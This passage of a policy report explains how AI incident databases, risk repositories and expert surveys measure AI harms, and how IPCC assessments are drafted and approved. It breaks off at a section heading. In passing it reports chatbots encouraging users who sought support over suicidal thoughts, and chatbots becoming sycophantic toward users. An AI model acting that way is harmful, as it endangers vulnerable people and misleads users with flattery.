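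Both databases cover some parts of the world much better than others. All ten of the monitor's entries dated 13 November 2026 concerned events in Europe or the United States. One day is a small sample, but researchers who use the databases describe the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, took its cases from these two databases and a third, and notes that all three rely mainly on English-language sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to American investors, warns that large, English-speaking AI companies are over-represented.

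### The OECD's study of media coverage

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) used the monitor's data to examine which harms were getting more attention. It sorted media reports into 14 thematic clusters, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracked each cluster's share of the coverage over time. It found that some themes took up a growing share, some came and went, and others declined.

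A theme's share of reported incidents can fall while its incidents become more common. Suppose the media reported 100 privacy incidents out of 1,000 in one year and 150 out of 3,000 in the next. Privacy's share would fall from 10% to 5%, even though the number of reported privacy incidents rose by half. A government would be wrong to cut its privacy work because of that decline.

Shares are still useful because they partly correct for the growth in AI news. According to the monitor's front page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, some of the difference between earlier and later years may come from the change of method.

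Governments can therefore learn from the study what journalists in many countries are noticing, but not which harms are becoming more common. Knowing what journalists notice still has some diplomatic value, since ministers respond to the news as well as to harm.

### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

Incident counts are rising. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AI Incident Database had recorded more incidents by October 2025 than in all of 2024. Its editors added 108 numbered incidents in the three months to January 2026, 109 in the next three and 148 in the three after that.

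Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that raw counts mix up at least three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to get reported. McGregor is one of the co-authors, so this criticism comes partly from the founder of the database. The relationship is roughly:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

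The following invented figures show how misleading the count on its own can be.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 1 |
| Actual harms | 200 | 300 |
| Share of harms recorded | 25% | 40% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 120 |

Recorded incidents more than double and actual harm rises by only 50%, even though each use has become half as dangerous. A company could correctly cite the falling rate, while a victims' group could correctly cite the rising total. Governments can easily have the same argument in a negotiation if they have not agreed which number matters.

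The share of harms that reaches a database can also fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine. The study suggests that the second effect is much stronger. If so, the counts may understate the growth in harm.

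To separate these effects, Mengesha and colleagues first define who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event they are counting and over what period. They then estimate the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. If both are rising, they call the problem escalating. If exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, they call it mitigating. If the data is too poor, they do not classify the problem.

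One study counted incidents and estimated the number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. A language model found two fully matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of such conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries described individual people, while others were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Counting entries is a poor way to measure harm because one entry can represent a single death or thousands of conversations.

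Incident rates are much easier to calculate for self-driving cars, because companies and regulators can count the miles driven. McGregor uses these cars as his example of a technology that is becoming safer per mile as it spreads. For most other AI systems, outsiders rarely know how many people use them or how often.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Statisticians use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many incidents no database has recorded. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then catch a second group and see how many have tags. If few do, the population is probably large.

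Suppose one database holds 400 incidents, another holds 300, and 120 appear in both. The first database contains 120 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 40%. If the second database is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should hold about 40% of those too. Its 400 incidents would then be 40% of the total:

400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

Together the databases hold 580 different incidents (400 + 300 − 120), so about 420 are missing from both.

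The calculation works only if the two samples are independent, so that an incident in one database is no more likely to be in the other. Suppose instead that both databases draw on the same newspapers and share 200 incidents. The estimate falls to 400 × 300 / 200 = 600. Together the databases hold 500 different incidents, so only 100 seem to be missing.

The formula may not estimate the total number of incidents. If there were really 1,000 incidents but newspapers covered only 600, two databases that independently took 400 and 300 incidents from those 600 would share about 200, and the formula would give 600. That is a correct estimate of how many incidents the newspapers covered, but it leaves out the other 400, which had no chance of entering either database.

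Poor matching causes the opposite error. If 40 of the 200 shared incidents go unmatched, perhaps because the reports are in different languages, the measured overlap drops to 160 and the estimate rises to 750. The OECD monitor's four-day limit could easily produce such missed matches.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a more advanced version of the method to estimate that existing records captured about 62% to 81% of migrant deaths on that route. The model allowed for the fact that some events, such as large shipwrecks, are more likely to appear in several sources, though some dependence between the sources may remain. Applying the method to the two main AI databases would also run into dependence, because both rely heavily on published news. The estimated total would probably be too low, and least reliable for countries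 with little press coverage.

International news covers some regions much less than others. Eisensee and Strömberg found in 2007 that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media, according to *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025). AI incidents are usually less dramatic than disasters, so the gap in their coverage could be at least as large.

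Counts in the AI Incident Database depend partly on where its editors search. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local coverage for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Similar things probably happen in dozens of countries where nobody has looked, and Atherton warns against reading the cluster as a sign that a tenth of the world's AI incidents happen in Kosovo. His earlier searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites had also turned up old cases, such as faked videos of well-known Croatians and Bulgarians selling medical products.

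Harms that build up slowly are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event for a journalist to report. In its data, every account of harm to a child came from someone other than the child, such as a reporter, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit.

### Legal duties and confidential reports

Companies sometimes know about incidents that no journalist has heard of, so a few governments have started to require them to report incidents. The table compares these laws with news-based databases and confidential reporting in aviation, as of December 2026.

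| Source | What it covers | Status | What other countries can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based AI databases | Harms, near harms and (at the OECD) hazards that someone has made public | Running | Every entry |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Little practical effect before December 2027 | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No duty to publish reports |
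| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control at a few frontier developers | In force since January 2026 | No duty to publish reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | From 2027 | No duty to publish reports |
| Confidential aviation reports | Errors and near misses that staff choose to report | Established for decades | Anonymised reports, in the American scheme |

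Article 73 is the broadest of these legal duties, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed that part of the act. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdictions with AI-specific reporting requirements. Most AI systems in use worldwide are therefore outside any such scheme.

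These laws should produce better evidence than newspapers do, since a developer can examine its own logs and a regulator can ask follow-up questions. But a diplomat from Kenya or Brazil has no right to see that evidence. For now, countries can share only the news-based records, despite their gaps. An agreement to exchange anonymised summaries of the reports filed under these laws would help, and the OECD's form could supply a common format.

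Companies have a strong reason to write down as little as possible because, as McGregor explains, a detailed, honest account of how a product hurt someone is what that person's lawyer would want to find. In March 2026, an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor thinks this fear of liability is the main reason companies have not joined the shared system he hoped for in 2018.

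Aviation reduced this fear by treating a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database, so an airline in another country can learn from a near miss without knowing who was flying. These voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often errors happen either. But aviation authorities also investigate accidents and know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accident rates separately.

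The comparison with AI works well for accidents such as Toyooka's but badly for deliberate misuse. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27 of the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, more than any other group. Scammers will not file confidential reports, even if reporting carries no blame. Banks, platforms and victims would have to file them instead, and they often do not know which AI system the scammer used.

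McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, in which someone attacks or breaks into an AI system. Governments already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that such sharing protects them too. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the competing terms and create a path to federal incident reporting that starts with voluntary steps. Rival governments may also find security data easier to exchange, but such data would leave out much of what the news-based databases now hold, including wrongful arrests after faulty face matches and chatbots' conversations with suicidal teenagers.

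## Risk repositories: how a common list of AI risks is built and what its categories decide

Incident databases record events that have already happened, so they are of little use to a government worried about harms nobody has seen yet. Researchers have written dozens of lists of such harms, but the lists overlap and use the same words for different things. "Privacy" can mean that a model should not leak personal details from its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance. Two delegations could therefore agree to protect privacy from AI but understand that commitment quite differently.

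The AI Risk Repository merges these lists into one. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland in Australia maintain it as a free spreadsheet. It links each risk to its source document, with quotations and page numbers.

### How the team built the list

For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched seven preprint servers and a large index of academic papers in April 2024, looking for English-language documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

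Two researchers then read titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their decisions and moved promising documents up the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the software was no longer finding anything relevant, so nobody looked at the other 9,343. This shortcut saves a lot of time, but it nearly missed one of four papers the team already considered essential. The software had ranked that paper several thousand records down the queue, and the researchers reached it only after switching to a different model. The final set had 43 documents, fewer than half of which came from the search.

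Next, the team copied every risk into the spreadsheet as it appeared in the source document. Categories and subcategories count as separate entries, so one document can contribute both "privacy risks" and "leaking sensitive information". A risk that appears in 30 documents has at least 30 entries. The repository therefore covers far fewer distinct risks than it has entries.

To sort the entries, the team started with existing classifications and changed them where entries did not fit. For causes, they used a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. For types of harm, they used a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks from a group led by Laura Weidinger at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Many entries about unsafe AI systems fitted none of its six categories, so the team added a seventh. The other six follow DeepMind's quite closely, so categories that a company's researchers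 wrote for language models now shape how the repository sorts risks from every kind of AI.

The first release, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) announced that August, held 777 risks. The list has since more than doubled.

| Version | Frameworks | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 56 | about 1,070 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

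The project's web pages are inconsistent about these figures. The version history in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) adds up to 74 frameworks, which matches the 2026 paper, but the same page also gives 65. In November 2026, another of the project's pages still gave "more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks". The lower figures are left over from April 2025. Even 74 is slightly high, because the team could not extract any risks from two of those documents.

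### Two ways to classify a risk

The causal taxonomy describes how a risk comes about, using three categories:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes it
- **Intent:** whether it is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal
- **Timing:** whether it occurs before or after deployment, when people start using the system

Each category also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains by type of hazard or harm. The last column of the table comes from the April 2025 version by Slattery and colleagues.

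| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 12% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% |
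| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human work; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of reliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 26% |

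Suppose a campaigner uses a chatbot to flood social media with fake news about a rival candidate. The cause is human, intentional and post-deployment. The case belongs in the malicious actors domain, with disinformation, rather than in the misinformation domain, whose false-information subdomain covers systems that spread falsehoods "inadvertently".

If a voter instead asks the chatbot about the candidate and it invents the same false story by mistake, the cause is classified as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and the domain as misinformation. This classification directs a regulator to the chatbot rather than the campaigner.

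People who use the categories also need to check which version they have, because the numbering differs. In the 2026 paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses these numbers, so "risk 4.2" in a negotiating text could mean either category. The AI Incident Database, which uses software to apply the MIT categories to its own incidents, lists 23 subdomains, probably because it follows an older version.

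### What the individual frameworks leave out

The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covers 20. In the April 2025 data, the most complete is a framework by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, which omits unequal performance across groups, the loss of a shared sense of reality, the devaluation of human work, and AI welfare. (Its printed total is 19, apparently because the sum leaves out multi-agent risks, in which several AI systems interact badly.) The first full International AI Safety Report, which governments backed, covers 11.

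This comparison can help diplomats see where two countries' lists overlap. The April 2025 version includes a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, and one from NIST, the American standards agency. The Chinese document covers 15 subdomains and the American one 10. Seven appear in both: discrimination, toxic content, privacy, false information, disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons, and lack of transparency. Only the Chinese document covers competitive dynamics and AI pursuing its own goals, and only the American one covers overreliance and environmental harm.

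Those seven would be a sensible place to start a discussion, although people may mean different things by the same heading. The classification's reliability is also uncertain, because usually only one researcher coded each entry and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way.

### Why a common entry is not a likely harm

The shares of entries are not a ranking of dangers, because they depend heavily on how finely authors divide a subject. In the April 2025 data, 63% of documents discuss unfair discrimination and only 33% discuss toxic content, yet toxic content has more entries (8% against 6%). Writers on toxic content tend to list types such as hate speech, violence and pornography separately, and each one adds to the count.

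How often a risk appears in the literature also depends on fashion. More than nine in ten of the documents date from after 2020, and language models are the type of AI they most often specify. Authors also borrow from one another, so a risk can become common because an early paper included it. None of this affects how likely the harm is or how many people it would hurt. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture likelihood, severity or how risks interact.

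If a government divided its safety budget by number of entries, it would spend about eight times as much on toxic content as on competitive dynamics, in which companies or states cut corners to beat rivals. Competitive dynamics makes up about 1% of entries, but experts the same group later surveyed put it among the five most severe risks.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

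The experts rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as before and one in which they take practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

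The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Share of repository entries | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 5% | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 4% | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3% | 12.8% | 5–10% |

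The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With practical measures, five stayed above 10%: three from the table (dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and power centralisation), plus environmental harm and inequality. "Catastrophic" covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths and a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which the world economy could absorb. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

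The order of the top five risks means little, since their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Readers also cannot add up the 18 probabilities to conclude that some catastrophe is almost certain, because the experts did not estimate a combined probability and the risks are probably connected.

The experts' typical estimates of harm were fairly close, but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no precedent, such as AI pursuing its own goals. When each expert chose three top concerns from the full list, even the most popular, cyberattacks and weapons, got only 26.8% of them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity.

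They also judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments to be the most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better data could resolve from those it cannot. Data could show who is exposed to a risk, for example, but not whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers do with it. Negotiators would face the same problem when deciding which countries should pay for safety.

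The panel was far from globally representative. About 79% of its members came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than average. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though one tournament defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. The survey is a better guide to priorities than the number of entries, but a minister should treat its percentages as informed opinion.

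### Whose worries get a category

The choice of categories affects which governments find their concerns on the list. The governance failure subdomain covers regulation that is too weak or too slow, but no subdomain covers overly strict regulation, a concern for governments that put growth first. A government determined to win the AI race may also see the category "competitive dynamics" as a criticism of its policy.

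Developing countries raised a different complaint in Geneva, about their lack of computing power, data and skills. The repository has no subdomain for being left without AI. The closest is power centralisation, which includes the unfair distribution of benefits, so the problem of countries being unable to afford AI falls in the same category as the problem of companies dominating it.

This partly reflects who wrote the sources. Of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version, 18 had a lead contact in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom, nine in China and eight in Germany. The paper's list of other countries includes India and Brazil but no African country. Excluding documents in other languages makes the imbalance harder to correct.

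The expert survey had a similar gap. Its scale of harms did not include harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts struggled to rate AI welfare, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their charts. They warn against taking AI welfare's low score as a sign that it is unimportant.

The causal taxonomy raises a more practical question about blame. In the April 2025 data, 70% of entries on unfair discrimination present AI as the cause and 15% present humans, even though, as the same paper explains, people program these systems and supply their training data. The team classified each risk by how the source document worded it, so the percentages partly reflect how researchers describe risks.

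The 2026 paper nevertheless suggests that regulators could use training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to humans and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI. This is a weak basis for policy because the attribution can depend on how a researcher worded the risk. If a hiring program discriminates, people chose its data and decided to sell it, even if the risk is attributed to AI.

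### Have definitions of AI moved people out of view?

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, makes a similar complaint about diplomatic texts. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), he compares four official definitions of AI and argues that such definitions have gradually stopped mentioning the people who build it.

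| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

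The wording partly supports Salvaggio. "Human-defined" disappeared in 2023 and did not return, and the UN panel describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning anyone's objectives. But the trend is not steady, because the EU put "designed" back, as Salvaggio himself points out. Even the 2019 definition did not mention developers or companies.

A definition in a law mainly determines which systems the law covers. The EU AI Act can define AI without mentioning people because its other articles give duties to companies. The OECD's 2023 wording may make those duties harder to avoid. Under the 2019 version, a company could have argued that no human had defined the objectives of a system that learned its objectives from data.

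Salvaggio's criticism is stronger against the UN panel, whose report contains no legal duties to make up for what the definition omits. He also objects to how the panel describes harm, for example when it writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. He replies that companies strengthened this habit by training models on human feedback, and that executives then released the models. He adds that the panel barely mentions the workers who label training data.

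The panel does give people some of the responsibility. Salvaggio quotes its statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", and wishes the rest of the report had followed it. But he goes too far in accusing the panel of mistaking engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour. Developers design the training but often learn only afterwards what habits it has produced, and they can be responsible for habits they did not intend.

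Such cases fit the MIT taxonomy's category of human, unintentional and pre-deployment risks. Only 4% of entries in the April 2025 version fall there, compared with 15% under AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The phrasing Salvaggio dislikes is therefore common in the research that panels read. The UN panel could avoid it without recommending any policy. "Companies trained chatbots in ways that made them flatter users" is as factual as "chatbots developed sycophancy", and it gives a regulator a better idea of whom to question.

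### Who uses the repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, says on its home page that governments use its work but does not name any there. Its *About Us* page, as of November 2026, claims more than 360 citations, 370,000 website users and 50 presentations and other engagements, including talks at NIST and at the SEC, the American financial regulator. These self-reported figures show that many people have heard of the repository and that some officials were willing to listen to a talk about it, but not that a ministry has changed a decision because of it.

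Some uses of the repository are easier to confirm, such as the AI Incident Database's labels and the UN scientific panel's passing citation. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, built part of its system of controls on the repository, according to the company's head of AI. Better evidence of government use would be a national risk register or consultation paper that adopted the 24 subdomains.

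Governments are easier to find among the repository's sources. Besides the NIST and TC260 documents, the team has added a British government paper written for the Bletchley summit. The 2025 International AI Safety Report is also one of the 74 frameworks, and the MIT project lists it among the publications that cite its work. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and has supplied the project's website with a quotation praising the repository. The repository, the report and the panel partly draw on one another, so a diplomat who finds the same risk in all three may not be seeing three independent judgments.

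## How the IPCC works and what climate and ozone science did for treaties

People who propose a global scientific assessment of AI usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. Its volunteer authors judge what published studies show and do no new research for it. Governments then negotiate the wording of the summaries. The scientific assessments of the ozone layer are less famous, although the treaty they inform has achieved much more than any climate treaty.

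### From an outline to an approved summary

The IPCC works in cycles of six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The sixth ran slightly longer, from 2015 to 2023. In each cycle, three working groups report on the physical science of climate change, on its impacts and how people can adapt, and on mitigation, which means limiting emissions. A shorter synthesis report then combines their findings. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a working group report goes through these steps:

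1. **Outline.** Experts and officials draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then agree on the outline, the schedule and the budget.
2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The bureau, a group whom governments elect to lead the work, selects from these names and can add others. It has to balance regions, gender, scientific views and experience of the IPCC.
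3. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who check that the authors deal with the comments.
4. **Approval.** Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. They then meet the authors and approve it line by line, agreeing on every sentence.

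Governments only "accept" the chapters behind the summary, meaning they agree that the report is balanced but do not negotiate its wording. A finding that some governments dislike can therefore disappear from the summary but remain in a chapter, where far fewer people will read it.

Governments start arguing over an IPCC report at the outline stage. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how some have opposed the term "fossil fuel" at this point, because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change.

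The sixth assessment involved 782 authors and 66,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. The IPCC (2024) counted the review comments:

| Report | First draft | Second draft | Final government review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 23,462 | 51,387 | 3,158 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation | 16,348 | 40,293 | 5,777 | 62,418 |
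| Mitigation | 21,703 | 32,555 | 4,954 | 59,212 |
| Synthesis | – | 6,841 | – | 6,841 |
| All | | | | 206,478 |

That is about 264 comments for each author, and the IPCC publishes the authors' responses to all of them. Reviewers still miss errors, and the 2007 assessment included a false prediction that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish within a few decades. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how this mistake and a 2009 scandal over climate scientists' conduct led the IPCC to change its procedures.

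Most governments take little part in the review. Only 47 commented on the physical science report, by the IPCC's figures. *The Politics of Approval* finds that 60% of the summary authors in the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries, and that about a third came from the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

### What "likely" means

IPCC authors have to express uncertainty in calibrated language, in which each term has a defined meaning. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement within it as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which rises with the number, quality and consistency of the studies.

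Confidence is not a probability. Where the authors can estimate one, they use a separate scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

In one sentence, the IPCC's 2021 physical science summary gives a "likely range" of 0.8°C to 1.3°C for the "total human-caused global surface temperature increase" from 1850–1900 to 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07°C.

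- **"Likely range"** means that the authors see at least a 66% probability that the true figure lies between 0.8°C and 1.3°C. They leave up to one chance in three that it does not.
- **"Total human-caused"** covers everything people do to the temperature. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, but particles of air pollution cool it and hide some of that warming.
- **The dates** compare two long periods, so that one unusually hot year cannot distort the result. The years 1850–1900 stand in for the climate before industry, because earlier temperature records are too sparse.
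- **The best estimate** is almost the same as the measured warming over the period, 1.06°C. People therefore probably caused practically all of it.

The sentence doesn't name any country or recommend anything, so a government could accept all of it and still insist that other countries cut their emissions first.

A fixed vocabulary helps negotiators because "likely" means the same thing in every chapter and to every delegation. It works less well for other readers. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read IPCC sentences tended to take "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's 90% threshold.

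### What governments get from approving the text

At an approval session, staff project the summary onto a large screen, and each sentence turns green once everyone has agreed to it. The authors sit on the podium and judge whether a proposed change fits the chapters. Delegates can ask for different wording or emphasis but cannot add anything the authors have not assessed. If many delegates object to a sentence, the chair sends it to a smaller group with two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If the smaller group cannot agree either, governments can record their disagreement in a footnote or agree to delete the sentence.

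Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved. De Pryck explains that people expect them not to question it in other negotiations, particularly the UN climate talks. A delegate who did so would be rejecting a sentence that their own colleagues had agreed to, perhaps only months earlier. The approval session also forces officials to read the findings closely and to hear scientists defend them.

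The authors also have some power. Governments once came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report of the fifth assessment. De Pryck quotes the philosopher John Broome, one of the report's authors, who said the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when authors threatened to resign. The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

### What approval does to the text

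*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments to test the common suspicion that governments water them down. All eight got longer, by 17% to 53%.

For one summary, on impacts and adaptation, the researchers sorted all 886 changes by purpose. Its authors had made 598 of these before the session, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The 288 changes made during the session more often concerned policy relevance or added examples. This suggests that most government comments improve the text or at least do little harm. But one of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote this summary, so he was partly assessing his own work.

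The same study found large cuts where a finding affected the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. In the 2014 mitigation summary, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income were removed. They would have shown how quickly emissions were growing in some developing countries, just as governments were arguing over who should cut emissions. Some authors complained afterwards that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them.

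Governments sometimes fail to remove findings they dislike. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget" (the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given limit). *Changing climate change* reports that the summary's authors had expected this and prepared their text carefully, and that the carbon budget was the last part of the summary to be approved. By Mach and colleagues' count, the findings on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

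Government objections can also weaken a sentence without removing it. In the draft of the 2023 synthesis summary, electricity from solar and wind was "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* quotes the version that replaced it after strong Saudi objections. In that version, keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to cleaner ones. Both sentences may be true, but a finance minister would learn much more from the draft.

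Approval also takes time. *Inside the IPCC*, a study based partly on interviews with authors, describes the approval sessions for the sixth assessment. The mitigation session in 2022 finished more than 40 hours late, and added qualifications had lengthened the summary by a third. One interviewee remembered "authors in tears and figures being dropped". The synthesis session in 2023 ended 49 hours late, after many delegates from developing countries had gone home. Only about forty governments took an active part in these sessions, so approval by all governments often means that most did not object.

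The study's interviewees thought a few delegations dragged out the sessions on purpose to win concessions from exhausted opponents. Other developing countries spoke a lot because they had supplied few of the report's authors and the approval session was their main chance to influence it.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments can also hold up an assessment long before they have a summary to approve. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and authors are already writing, but governments still have not agreed when the three working groups should publish. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) describes how decisions that used to be routine have become difficult.

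The disagreement is about the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's regular review of the world's progress on climate change. The next stocktake ends at a summit in late 2028. Many governments want all three reports before then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the summit, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

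Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the case for waiting. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them less than three years, and its opponents say that fitting the schedule to the stocktake politicises the science. At the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, governments narrowed the choice to four timetables. The mitigation report would come out in September 2028 under the fastest and July 2029 under the slowest. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even under the fastest timetable, only the physical science report would be ready in time.

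It is hard to tell concern for quality from a wish to delay. A country with few climate scientists needs more time to review thousands of pages, but an oil exporter, which has an interest in a stocktake that lacks a new report on cutting emissions, can make the same argument.

The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth to fail to agree on the timetable, and it also ended without a budget. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision in 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date may already have got it without persuading the others, because the IPCC decides by consensus and a few governments can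 delay a decision by continuing to disagree.

### Did the reports produce the climate treaties?

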